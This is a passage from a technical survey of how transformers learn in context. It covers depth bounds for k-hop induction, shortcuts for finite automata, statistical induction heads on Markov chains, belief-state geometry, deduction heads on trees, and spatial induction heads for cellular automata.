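| 16 | b | 14 | 12 | 8 | none |
| 14 | c | 12 | 10 | 6 | none |
| 12 | d | 10 | 8 | 4 | none |
| 10 | e | 8 | 6 | 2 | none |
| 8 | f | 6 | 4 | none | none |
| 6 | g | 4 | 2 | none | none |
| 4 | h | 2 | none | none | none |

Position 2 holds "i", the right answer. In general, $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops, so 11 layers are enough for a thousand. If $k$ is not a power of two, each position carries a second pointer that advances only in some layers. For 13 hops, for example, it advances by 1, 4 and 8.

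The heads in layers 3 to 5 use a pointer from an earlier layer in their queries and copy pointers from an earlier layer as their values. They therefore use query and value composition, while ordinary induction needs only key composition. The construction has one head per layer and vectors of fixed length, but it allows the queries, keys and values to be arbitrary functions of the residual stream, while real heads compute them linearly.

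Sanford and colleagues prove that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$ if the well-known one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is true. The conjecture is about a group of computers that exchange messages in rounds, where no computer has enough memory for the whole input. They receive the connections of a network with $N$ nodes and must decide whether these form one cycle or two cycles of half the size. According to the conjecture, this takes a number of rounds at least proportional to $\log N$.

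Such a group of computers can simulate a transformer layer in a constant number of rounds, and the cycle problem can be written as a $k$-hop task in which crossing one connection takes two hops. If a much shallower transformer could solve the $k$-hop task, the computers could therefore use it to solve the cycle problem too fast. The result applies when $k$ grows with the length of the text and the number of heads times the vector length stays well below $k$.

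Some related results do not depend on the conjecture. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a single attention-only layer with $k$ heads cannot make $k + 1$ hops. For deeper models, Kozachinskiy and colleagues describe a theorem by Chen and colleagues about a different task, a variant of applying $k$ functions in a row. Small transformers that can read only earlier positions need $k$ layers for this task, while those that can also read later positions need a number proportional to $\log k$. A language model therefore cannot always use doubling, though it can for $k$-hop induction because every hop leads to an earlier position.

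### Running a machine with a shallow network

In the eight-hop example, each pair of letters is like a line in a table of rules, which says where to go next. The prompt supplies the rules and the network follows them. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, study the case where the rules are in the weights and the prompt is a list of moves. A finite automaton has a finite set of states, and each input symbol $\sigma_t$ changes the state by a fixed rule:

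$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t).$$

A transformer can combine moves before applying them to a state. Applying them one at a time could take more steps than the network has layers, because each state depends on the one before, and a text can have thousands of moves while the network has only a few dozen layers.

Take a corridor of three rooms, where a step into the wall at either end has no effect. We can describe a move by listing where it takes someone who starts in room 1, 2 or 3:

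$$L = (1, 1, 2), \qquad R = (2, 3, 3).$$

We could follow a walker through the moves R L L R in four steps, or we could combine the moves in pairs without knowing where the walker started. R then L gives $(1, 2, 2)$, and L then R gives $(2, 2, 3)$. Combining these gives $(2, 2, 2)$, so the walker ends in room 2 from any starting point. Pairing takes two rounds instead of four steps, and 1,024 moves would take ten rounds. Any grouping gives the same result as long as the moves stay in order, so a network can combine many pairs in parallel.

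Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can do this for every finite automaton, with depth proportional to $\log T$ for $T$ moves and a width that grows modestly with the number of states. Many automata need only a fixed depth, whatever $T$ is. For example, a single layer can count the presses of a light switch by averaging over all positions, and an MLP can check whether the count is odd to tell if the light is on. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem from algebra breaks solvable automata, a large class, into counters like this and memory cells that inputs can reset. The resulting networks have fixed depth, but their width can be exponential in the number of states.

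Two layers are enough for a corridor of any length if the network can use an operation called max-pooling. The method is to find the last time the walker was at a wall, because the moves after that can simply be added up.

Other automata, such as one that tracks the order of five objects through a series of shuffles, probably have no solution of fixed depth. If a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width and precision could track the order for every $T$, two classes of parallel computation, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$, would be the same. Complexity theorists generally expect them to differ, but this is also unproved.

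These results give the phrase "approximate computational model" a precise meaning. Liu and colleagues say that a network simulates an automaton at length $T$ if it outputs the correct state after every move, for all possible sequences of $T$ moves. They call a family of such networks a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than $T$. A shortcut is a shallow parallel circuit that is exact up to the length it was built for, but it may have no guarantee beyond that length.

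A network like this could pass a test for a world model in its last layer, where the state of the corridor is available at every position. A probe for the walker's current room might detect little in earlier layers, because those layers hold combinations of moves. The construction gives limited support to the account based on induction heads, because its heads select which partial results to combine, its MLPs do much of the combining, and it doesn't require a head that searches for an earlier match.

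### Can training find these solutions?

Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens, with the number of hops, $k$, between 0 and 16. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could learn. Models with four layers could learn 4 hops, those with five could learn 8, and those with six could learn 16, as the construction predicts. The attention patterns closely matched the pointers in the proof.

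The training data may have helped, since each of these models was trained on every value of $k$ in the range, including the easy ones. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies a similar task of composing $k$ functions over $N$ items. It proves that for a broad class of learning methods, training on final answers alone takes a number of examples that grows like $N$ to a power proportional to $k$. If training starts with one-step compositions and then moves to two steps, four and so on, a transformer with depth proportional to $\log k$ can learn the task from a number of examples that is only polynomial in $N$ and $k$. Weights that solve the task exist in both cases, but training on final answers alone has little chance of finding them.

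Liu and colleagues also trained networks to simulate 19 automata on sequences of 100 moves. For each automaton, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences. But training was unstable, and accuracy fell sharply on longer sequences. On the light-switch task, it also fell when the number of presses had been rare in training. A network that counts presses and then looks up whether the count is odd would fail in this way. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that language models trained to track objects as they were shuffled learned a mechanism that closely resembles the tree of combined moves, sometimes after narrowing down the possibilities with an easier feature.

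Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much data this kind of learning takes. (The "induction" in their title refers to the step from $n$ to $n + 1$ in a mathematical proof, not to induction heads.) They trained six-layer transformers and one-layer recurrent networks to add up a list of numbers and give the remainder after division by $m$. With $m = 2$, this is the light-switch task. They searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded. The study took more than 200,000 training runs.

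Here are some of the results for lists of varying length, with an LSTM, a standard type of recurrent network, for comparison:

| Task | What the model had to output | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m=2$, up to 10 numbers | Final answer only | 549 examples | 21 |
| $m=2$, up to 20 numbers | Final answer only | not learned | 64 |
| $m=5$, up to 20 numbers | Running total at each number | about 2 million | 80 |
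| $m=5$, up to 20 numbers | Running totals after the whole list | 1,700 | 68,100 |

Only 2,044 lists fit the description in the first row, so the transformer needed more than a quarter of them. In the second row, it failed to learn a task that a single layer can represent, even though it had more than enough depth. This does not contradict the better results of Liu and colleagues, whose models received the correct state after every move and up to a million training sequences.

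The transformer clearly beats the LSTM only in the last row, where the models write out the running totals after the list. Each step is easy for the transformer because it can look up its previous total and the next number. The LSTM does worse because by then it has to hold the whole list in memory.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether models reuse what they learn at one length when they work at another. They divided the total number of examples needed to train a separate model for each length by the number needed to train one model for all lengths. A ratio above 1 means practice at one length helps with others. For transformers that wrote out running totals modulo 5, the ratio was 0.28, so one model for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as all the separate models together. Recurrent networks scored well above 1 when they had to give either the final answer alone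 or a total at each number.

This suggests that the transformers learned a separate solution for each length, much as a theorist might build a separate shortcut for each $T$, instead of learning one rule for updating a state. However, data requirements are indirect evidence about mechanism. The models were also small and the tasks artificial, so it is hard to say how much of this applies to large language models. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) moved the shuffling task a little closer to real training data by turning it into traces of running code, which the models learned by predicting the next token. Transformers still failed, while suitable recurrent networks did well.

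### Do transformers approximate Solomonoff induction?

The most ambitious claim is that transformers approximate the best possible method for predicting any computable sequence. Ray Solomonoff proposed this method in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), one of several works that make the claim, the weight of a sequence $x$ is

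$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U$ is a universal computer (one that can run any program), $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $x*$ is any output that begins with $x$. The probability that the next symbol is $b$ is $M(xb)/M(x)$.

Suppose only two programs fit the data, one of 10 bits that continues with 0 and one of 13 bits that continues with 1. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-13}$, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 8/9. If some program of $\ell$ bits generates the whole sequence, then $M(x)$ is always at least $2^{-\ell}$, so the method's total loss never exceeds $\ell$ bits, even if the sequence goes on forever. But no computer can carry out the method, because there are infinitely many programs and no general procedure can determine which will eventually produce the right output.

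Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, argue that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction more closely than other prediction methods do. One of their arguments is that transformers are universal, since several constructions show that they can emulate any program. A network might therefore hold a mixture of programs if its weights were an average of the weights that emulate each one.

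The second argument uses the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains small subnetworks that would perform well if trained alone. Training might then find the subnetworks that act like relevant programs and strengthen them, much as Solomonoff induction shifts weight to programs that fit the data.

Both arguments are weak. Showing that a network can emulate any one program, with weights chosen for that program, does not show that it can run many programs at once and weight them by length and fit. Averaging the weights of two networks does not generally average their predictions, because networks are nonlinear. Young and Witbrock themselves point out that the averaged programs would have to store their separate states in the same neurons. The lottery ticket argument also concerns training, whereas in-context learning concerns how a network with fixed weights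 responds to a new prompt.

They also discuss experimental evidence against their hypothesis. Delétang and colleagues found that transformers generalized well on tasks that a finite automaton can solve, and worse on tasks that need more powerful machines. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the outputs of random programs. Transformers were often the best on sequences up to the training length, but often the worst on longer ones. Their poor results on longer sequences may be partly due to how the experiment encoded positions.

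Young and Witbrock therefore suggest weaker hypotheses, including that transformers are mixtures of simpler machines such as finite automata. The mixture hypothesis fits the proofs better, since a transformer of modest depth can run any finite automaton. But those proofs construct a separate network for each automaton, and a mixture would also need a way to compare how well different automata fit the prompt.

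A theorist informally tested the stronger claim in a one-week project. If language models approximate Solomonoff induction, they should be good at predicting the outputs of random short programs, even though they were trained on ordinary text. The test used 10,000 binary sequences generated by such programs with a limit on running time, which the GPT-2 models read as zeros and ones separated by commas. The comparison included a transformer trained specifically on program outputs and some statistical models that predict from the last few symbols.

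GPT-2 did surprisingly well. The specially trained transformer was only slightly better, though it had received only about a tenth of the training that Google DeepMind gave the original version. All the transformers easily beat the statistical models. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, although they may have had a slight advantage on long sequences.

The claim passed a test it could have failed, but other explanations predict the same result. Short programs often produce repetitive output, and induction heads are good at continuing repetitions. The experiment did not include removing GPT-2's induction heads, so it does not show how much of the model's success depended on them. Any predictor that is biased toward simple patterns and can express a wide range of them should also do fairly well on such data, whether or not it weighs up programs.

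The claim also depends on the choice of universal computer $U$, which determines which programs are short. Changing $U$ changes the weight of any sequence by at most a constant factor. This factor matters less as data accumulate, but a single prompt may be too short to make it negligible. Someone who is free to choose $U$ after seeing GPT-2's predictions could make many predictors look like approximations of Solomonoff induction. A stricter test would fix $U$ in advance and use sequences for which a mixture of short programs and a mixture of finite automata predict different continuations.

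## Small transformers trained on sequences with hidden rules

Several methods of prediction could explain why GPT-2 did well on the outputs of short programs. Researchers get clearer evidence by training a small transformer on artificial sequences, each with its own randomly chosen rule that the model has to infer. Because the researchers decide how to generate the rules, they can often calculate the best possible prediction at each position and compare the model's prediction with it.

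### From guessing to counting pairs

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, sampled a new first-order Markov chain with two or three possible tokens for every training sequence. The best prediction is very nearly the add-one estimate from the previous section, which counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current token and adds one to the count for every possible token.

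Take the sequence "a b a a b a b b a". The current token is "a". It has four earlier occurrences, and "b" followed three of them. Three strategies give different probabilities that "b" comes next:

| Strategy | Calculation | Probability of "b" |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Single-token counts | 4 of the 9 tokens are "b" | 0.44 |
| Pair counts | (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) | 0.67 |

The transformers went through these strategies in order as they trained. Their loss fell quickly to the level of single-token counts, stayed near it for a long time, and then suddenly dropped almost to the best possible level. In transformers with one layer, the second drop never happened.

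By the end of training, the two-layer models had the attention patterns of an induction circuit, with a statistical induction head in the second layer.

Single-token counts seem to have delayed the formation of the circuit. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains in which these counts carried no information, the models learned pair counting much faster, even when tested on the original chains. A simplified model suggests that the two layers take time to form because the first gets a useful learning signal only once the second has begun to match identical tokens. Until then, the model moves towards using single-token counts.

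When the next token depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer went through one more stage and again came close to the best prediction. Models with one head per layer learned only the statistics of token pairs. *What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that a transformer with one head per layer can do this task, but training did not find such a solution here. The models had no MLPs, which may have mattered.

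The evidence that these models use induction heads is their attention patterns and the match between their predictions and the add-one pair counts. This evidence is correlational, since the main experiments did not include ablating the heads. Still, a two-layer attention-only model has few other ways to count pairs.

### Soft matches and pseudocounts

A head that divided its attention evenly among exact matches would give "b" a probability of 3/4 in the example above, which is higher than the best prediction of 0.67. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show how the marker at the start of a sequence can correct this. Suppose the marker's value vector is an even mixture of all the tokens, and the head gives it twice as much attention as it gives one match. The prediction for "b" becomes

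$$\frac{3 + 2 \times \tfrac12}{4 + 2} = 0.67.$$

The attention on the marker works as pseudocounts, which are imaginary observations added to the real ones. The pseudocounts matter less as real matches accumulate.

A second problem arises when the next token depends on the last $k$ tokens, because exact matches for a long context are rare. The constructions in the previous section multiply the attention scores by a large number so that near-matches get almost no weight. With a smaller multiplier, near-matches also contribute. In the simplest version of D'Angelo and colleagues' construction, the probability of token $x$ is

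$$\frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_j e^{\beta m_j}\,[x_j = x]}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_j e^{\beta m_j}},$$

where $m_j$ is the number of places at which the $k$ tokens before position $j$ agree with the last $k$ tokens of the text. The bracket is 1 if the token at $j$ is $x$ and 0 otherwise, $|V|$ is the number of possible tokens, and $e^\kappa$ is the weight on the start marker.

Suppose $k = 2$, $e^\beta = 4$ and there is no start marker. The current pair of tokens has occurred once before, followed by "b". At four other positions, only one of the two tokens matches, and the next token was "a" three times and "b" once. An exact match has weight 16 and a half match has weight 4, so "b" gets a probability of $20/32 = 0.63$. Exact matching alone would have given it a probability of 1. If the pair had occurred ten times, always followed by "b", the same formula would give $164/176 = 0.93$. Partial matches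 therefore affect the head's prediction much less when there are many exact matches. Language models based on word counts used similar methods, known as smoothing, long before transformers.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on chains with five tokens and $k = 2$. In one set of chains, the probabilities after each pair of tokens were independent of those after every other pair. The trained models came close to the Bayes-optimal predictor, the best possible given the text and the distribution of chains, both with and without a start marker. They used partial matches without the marker and pseudocounts with it.

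In another set, pairs that ended in the same token tended to have similar continuations. On this set, the models used partial matches even with a marker and did better than any fixed pseudocount. They also gave more weight to a match on the more recent token, which fits the way the chains were generated. A hand-built model with only two adjustable numbers performed as well as the fully trained transformers.

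The softness of the matching therefore acts as a simple structural prior, an assumption stored in the weights about which contexts behave alike. The counts come from the text. The circuit is an induction circuit with an extra head that copies from two positions back. The trained model's weights, attention and predictions closely match those of the hand-built model, which is good evidence for the mechanism, but the study does not test it by ablation.

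### Memorising chains or inferring new ones

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited data. A model that is trained on a new chain with every sequence gains nothing by memorising chains. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) instead drew a fixed set of chains over ten tokens and trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on sequences from that set.

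Such a model can either count token pairs in the sequence, which works for any chain, or store the training chains in its weights and use the sequence to identify which one generated it. The second method needs less text, because identifying one of 64 equally likely chains takes six bits of information, whereas an unknown chain over ten tokens has 90 free probabilities to estimate.

Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them and failed on new ones, while models trained on more formed statistical induction heads and could predict new chains. With at most a few thousand training chains, the models eventually lost this ability and went back to memorising, which gave a lower training loss. Gibson and colleagues estimate that a model trained on more than about 7,000 chains would keep this ability indefinitely, extrapolating from how long memorisation took to take over in smaller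 sets.

The lower threshold depended on which circuit formed first. Slowing down learning in the first-layer attention that induction needs roughly doubled the threshold. Making memorising easier, by giving the model the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, raised it tenfold. At 94 chains, the random starting weights determined which of the two solutions otherwise identical models learned.

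To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues ablated the connections between components one at a time, replacing what each carried with its average. The inferring models had an induction circuit, although much of the information passed through the first MLP on its way to the second attention layer. The memorising models also began with a previous-token head, but their second attention layer did not look for matches. It averaged over the whole sequence:

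$$\varphi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i),$$

where $\lambda$ is the first MLP's encoding of a pair of neighbouring tokens. The second MLP combined this average, called a task vector, with the current token to produce a prediction. When the researchers took the task vector from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it while the model was processing a sequence from chain A, the model predicted according to chain B.

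The task vector arguably passes both tests for a world model. Probes could recover the probability that the sequence came from each stored chain from it, and changing the vector changed the predictions in the expected way. But this world model depends on averaging and MLPs rather than an induction head, and the knowledge of each chain is in the weights.

A variant of this circuit can handle new chains. Gibson and colleagues restricted the second attention layer to averaging, which rules out an induction head. With many training chains and a wide enough residual stream, the model still learned to predict chains it had not seen. So even in this simple setting, success on a new rule doesn't show that a model uses induction heads.

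Varied data also matters for plain copying. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained a two-layer model on sequences in which a segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice. When they drew the segment from a pool of fewer than 740, the model did not learn the general copying rule within 20,000 training steps, though it could memorise a small pool.

### Random formal languages

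In a Markov chain of this kind, the current token is the state. Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, used processes whose state is hidden. They generated random finite automata with up to 12 states and 18 symbols, and gave each model 10 to 20 strings from one automaton. The test automata were new, so a model had to learn each language from the prompt. It could do this by reconstructing the automaton and tracking its state, or by counting what tends to follow the last few symbols.

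The attention patterns suggested that the model was counting. In a model with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token, which together gave each position information about the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the last two symbols. If the text ended in "n h", for example, it attended to the tokens that had followed "n h" earlier in the text. A head that tracked the automaton's state might be expected to favour tokens that the automaton had produced from the same state, but this head did not.

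Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head. It is a clear example of a longer stack of heads, because two previous-token heads work in succession to prepare the match, but the match is still on tokens.

The model's predictions told a similar story. The researchers measured how far apart two sets of predictions were on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). These are the distances from a 12-layer transformer trained on 2,500 examples:

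| Compared with | Distance |
|---|---|
| Another transformer with different random starting weights | 0.11 |
| A small network that received only frequencies based on the last two symbols or fewer | 0.16 |
| The Baum–Welch algorithm, which tries to reconstruct the automaton | 0.31 |
| The true probabilities | 0.36 |

Probes could also detect whether two positions shared a hidden state, and did so better for transformers than for other architectures. This is weak evidence that the transformers tracked the state, because the last two symbols often narrow down the possible states and a probe could use them.

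Akyürek and colleagues built fixed n-gram heads into other architectures, including RetNet. Heads that matched one and two symbols raised RetNet's accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%, about the same as the transformer's 92.6%. This shows that n-gram matching is enough to close the gap, but not that the transformer's own accuracy depends on it, since the study did not ablate the learned heads. Adding n-gram heads to a transformer trained on ordinary text also lowered its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain its predictions are, by 6.7%.

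### Beliefs about a hidden state

When the state of a process is hidden, the best predictor tracks the probability of each state. This set of probabilities is called a belief state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai et al., 2024) explains it with a process that repeats three stages in order: Z outputs 0, O outputs 1, and R outputs a random digit. Suppose the three stages are equally likely at first.

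If the next digit is 1, it is twice as likely to have come from O, which always produces a 1, as from R, which produces a 1 half the time. The process then moves on one stage, so it is now at R with probability 2/3 and at Z with probability 1/3. If another 1 follows, it must have come from R, so the process is now at Z. If a 0 follows instead, the process is equally likely to be at Z or O.

In general, if $b_i$ is the probability of state $i$ and the next token is $x$, the new belief is

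$$b'_j = \frac{\sum_i b_i\, T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,m} b_i\, T^{(x)}_{im}},$$

where $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ produces $x$ and moves to state $j$.

A belief state can contain more information than the next prediction requires. The next digit is 0 with probability 1/2 both when Z and O are equally likely and when the process is certainly at R. But the digit after that is 0 with probability 1/4 in the first case and with certainty in the second. A network that distinguished these cases would represent information about the process that doesn't affect its next prediction.

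Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on a different process with three hidden states. Each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this process the points form a fractal. A linear regression from the final layer's activations closely reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled which inputs belonged to which belief states, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the fit was not an artefact of the regression.

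In this process, each hidden state favours a different token, so the next-token probabilities determine the belief state. The final layer has to represent those probabilities anyway, which makes the result less surprising. Shai and colleagues mention further experiments in which the pattern was spread over earlier layers instead of appearing in the last one. They suggest this happens when different belief states give the same next-token prediction, because the last layer no longer needs to distinguish them.

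All of this evidence comes from decoding. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the network carries out the updates. The experiment also did not identify which heads produce the pattern, so it does not directly support an account based on induction heads.

Attention is also poorly suited to the exact update, which works through the tokens in order. For example, suppose a process with three hidden states stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step, and otherwise moves to one of the other two at random. It then produces the current state's token with probability 0.85, and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075. Starting from equal probabilities, one "a", the token for state A, raises the belief in that state from 0.33 to 0.85. Before the next token, the chance that the process has changed state lowers the belief to 0.77. A second "a" then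 raises it to 0.97, an increase of 0.20, compared with 0.52 for the first.

How much an "a" should change the belief depends on everything that came before it, but in the first layer the value vector for an "a" is the same whatever came before it. The attention head can give less weight to distant tokens, which allows for evidence going out of date, but it still adds up contributions that were computed separately. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) analyse this kind of approximation, in which attention updates beliefs for the whole text in parallel.

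Later layers and MLPs can improve on the approximation. The exact updates are matrix products apart from the final division, so in principle a deeper network could combine them in pairs, like the moves in the corridor example. A head that weights tokens by distance doesn't search for a match, so it is not an induction head. If transformers track hidden states in this way, they may rely little on matching.

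### Climbing a tree one edge at a time

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) provides the best causal evidence for a long stack. Each prompt listed the connections of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, followed by a goal and the root, and a six-layer transformer had to output the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

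The path is easier to find backwards, because each node has only one parent. Suppose the prompt lists these edges, with the parent first:

p → s, r → q, s → g, r → p

The goal is g and the root is r. The model works as follows:

1. In layer 1, attention copies each parent into the position of its child, so the position of g now also contains s. The final position receives the goal, g.
2. In layer 2, the final position looks for the edge that ends in g and copies its parent, s.
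3. In layer 3, it looks for the edge that ends in s and copies p.
4. In layer 4, it looks for the edge that ends in p and finds r, the root. The first step from the root is therefore to p.

Brinkmann and colleagues use the name "deduction heads" for the heads after the first layer. These resemble induction heads but work in the opposite direction. A deduction head matches the token at a position and copies the preceding token, which an earlier head has stored at that position. In the tree model, each deduction head also uses the token copied by the previous one as its query, so query composition repeats over several layers.

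To test this, the researchers replaced a head's output with the same head's output on a different tree. The two trees had the same node at the height the head was supposed to have reached, so if the explanation was right, the swap should not hurt performance. The model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges. This is stronger evidence than ordinary ablation because it tests what the head's output represents as well as whether the model needs it.

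For longer paths, the model also climbed from other nodes, using unrelated token positions as working memory, and then joined the partial paths. When that was not enough, it used a rule of thumb based on whether the current node's children were leaves. The heads in the last two layers no longer behaved like deduction heads on these longer paths. The network combined a systematic procedure with heuristics, as Li and colleagues would expect of many networks.

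The backward climb takes one layer per edge, whereas each extra layer in the doubling construction for $k$-hop induction doubles the distance covered. A model can also write out intermediate steps instead of using more layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies a one-layer transformer that writes out the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it.

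### Matching on roles instead of tokens

In the tree, every match is still between copies of the same token. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, found a circuit that matches on a feature the network has to compute. Their prompts define symbols as colours and give an example of a function, such as:

A = red, B = blue, D = pink, A S D = pink red

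The question is "B S A". In the example, S reversed the order, so the answer is "red blue". The model had to learn both the colours and the function from the prompt. The model had two encoder layers, which read the whole prompt in both directions, and two decoder layers, which wrote the answer. It answered 98% of new combinations correctly.

The circuit solves the problem by labelling each colour with the position of its letter. One encoder head connects A in the definitions to A in the question, where it is third, and another passes the label "third" to "red". Other heads link "pink", the first colour in the example's answer, to D, which is third in "A S D". A decoder head retrieves this position, and the output head attends to the colour with the matching label, "red", and copies it. For the second colour, the same steps lead to "first" and therefore to "blue".

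Tang and colleagues traced this path by ablating heads and measuring how much of the output head's behaviour remained when they kept only one of its inputs. Then they swapped the position information for A and B at the start of the path. The output head's attention moved from "red" to "blue", as expected from their account. The swap did not fully control the model's answers, because other heads performed a similar function. The causal evidence is therefore stronger for the attention pattern than for the final output.

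As in induction, one head in this circuit writes a label and a later head matches on it. This directly supports the claim that stacked heads can match on computed features, since "third in the question" is a role that any symbol can fill. But the matching heads are not induction heads, because none of the main steps finds an earlier token and copies its successor. The comparison with language models is also less direct because this model has an encoder, which can read later positions as well as earlier ones.

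### A shared subspace between earlier and later heads

Song and colleagues also tracked composition while training their two-layer copying model, which had one head per layer. After about 2,000 steps, the main directions the first head wrote to suddenly lined up with those the second head read from. At the same time, the model began to copy repeated segments that were longer than any in training and had different token frequencies. The timing fits an induction circuit, but the evidence in this small model is correlational.

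In the pretrained language model GPT-2, they then combined the query-key matrices of the strongest induction heads to find a 50-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. When they edited a quarter of the model's attention heads so that the heads' query-key calculations could not use this subspace, accuracy at copying repeated segments fell sharply, but it fell only slightly when the same heads could use only this subspace. Larger models gave similar results with subspaces of about 5% of the residual stream's dimensions.

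Song and colleagues also swapped query-key matrices among the induction heads, which did little damage, while replacing them with matrices from other heads did much more. The induction heads therefore seem to use the same format for the information they receive from previous-token heads. Merullo and colleagues found no low-dimensional channel between such heads in GPT-2 small, but this doesn't contradict the result, since they looked for components that write in a single direction and this subspace has 50 dimensions.

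The same heads matter for more than literal copying. When Song and colleagues removed 50 induction heads from language models with roughly 7 to 11 billion parameters, the models could still sort familiar objects into categories from examples in the prompt. When arbitrary symbols replaced the category names, removing induction heads reduced accuracy much more than removing random heads. On school mathematics problems, removing 250 induction heads from the larger Llama2-70B cut accuracy from 59% to 1%, while removing 250 random heads left it at 50%. The model wrote out its working, so it may have needed the heads mainly to copy earlier results into later steps.

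## Learning which cells are neighbours in cellular automata

In the Markov chains of the previous section, the tokens that determine the next one come directly before it. This is rarely true of spatial data. In a map written out row by row, a place and its neighbour to the north can be far apart in the sequence, so a circuit that matches on the last few tokens compares the wrong ones. Kazemian and colleagues studied whether transformers can learn to bring neighbours together before matching. They used cellular automata, where the dependence on neighbours is exact and the best possible prediction has a simple formula.

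### Rule 110

In a cellular automaton, all the cells change state at the same time. In the elementary automata, the simplest kind, the cells form a row, each is 0 or 1, and a cell's next state depends on its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. A rule is therefore a table with eight entries, and there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. This is Rule 110:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
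|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state of the centre cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 110. The rule is simple but Turing-complete, so it can carry out any computation from a suitable starting row.

Here is Rule 110 on a ring of eight cells, where the last cell and the first are neighbours:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
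|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who saw only these rows could work out most of the rule. The change from step 0 to step 1 reveals six of the eight entries. The other two, for 101 and 111, are first used at step 2. The transformers have the same task, since the prompt contains the first few steps but not the table.

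### How writing out rows scatters neighbours

The problem is easier to see in two dimensions. One of the grids that Kazemian and colleagues used has six rows of six cells, and its opposite edges join. A cell's next state depends on five cells: itself and the cells above, below, left and right. The sequence lists the cells row by row, with a separator after each row, so one step takes 42 tokens. The five cells that determine a new cell are then at these distances back in the sequence:

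| Cell in the previous step | From a cell in the middle | From the top left corner |
|---|---|---|
| Above | 49 | 7 |
| Left | 43 | 37 |
| Same place | 42 | 42 |
| Right | 41 | 41 |
| Below | 35 | 35 |

No two rows of the neighbourhood are next to each other in the sequence. The distances between neighbours also change at the edges of the grid. A head that always read 49 tokens back would find the cell above for most of the grid, but for a cell in the top row it would read the right position from one time step too early.

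The network has a learned position table, which gives each place in the sequence its own vector. These vectors initially encode no geometry. The separators provide a hint about where rows end, but the network must learn anything else it uses about which cells are neighbours during training.

### Gathering and matching

Kazemian and colleagues define a spatial induction head as a two-layer circuit. Layer 1 gathers the states of the relevant neighbours into each position. Layer 2 looks for earlier cells with the same neighbourhood pattern and averages the states those cells took.

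In the elementary case, each position has to gather four cells. A language model predicts a cell from the position just before it, so at cell $z$ the model is predicting cell $z+1$. For that it needs cells $z$, $z+1$ and $z+2$ of the previous step. But the same position will also serve later as a past case, and then it has to show what led to its own state, which was cells $z-1$, $z$ and $z+1$. Together these are the cells at offsets

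$$\{-1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 2\}$$

from the current one. Kazemian and colleagues call them the routing cells. In the two-dimensional grid above there are eight.

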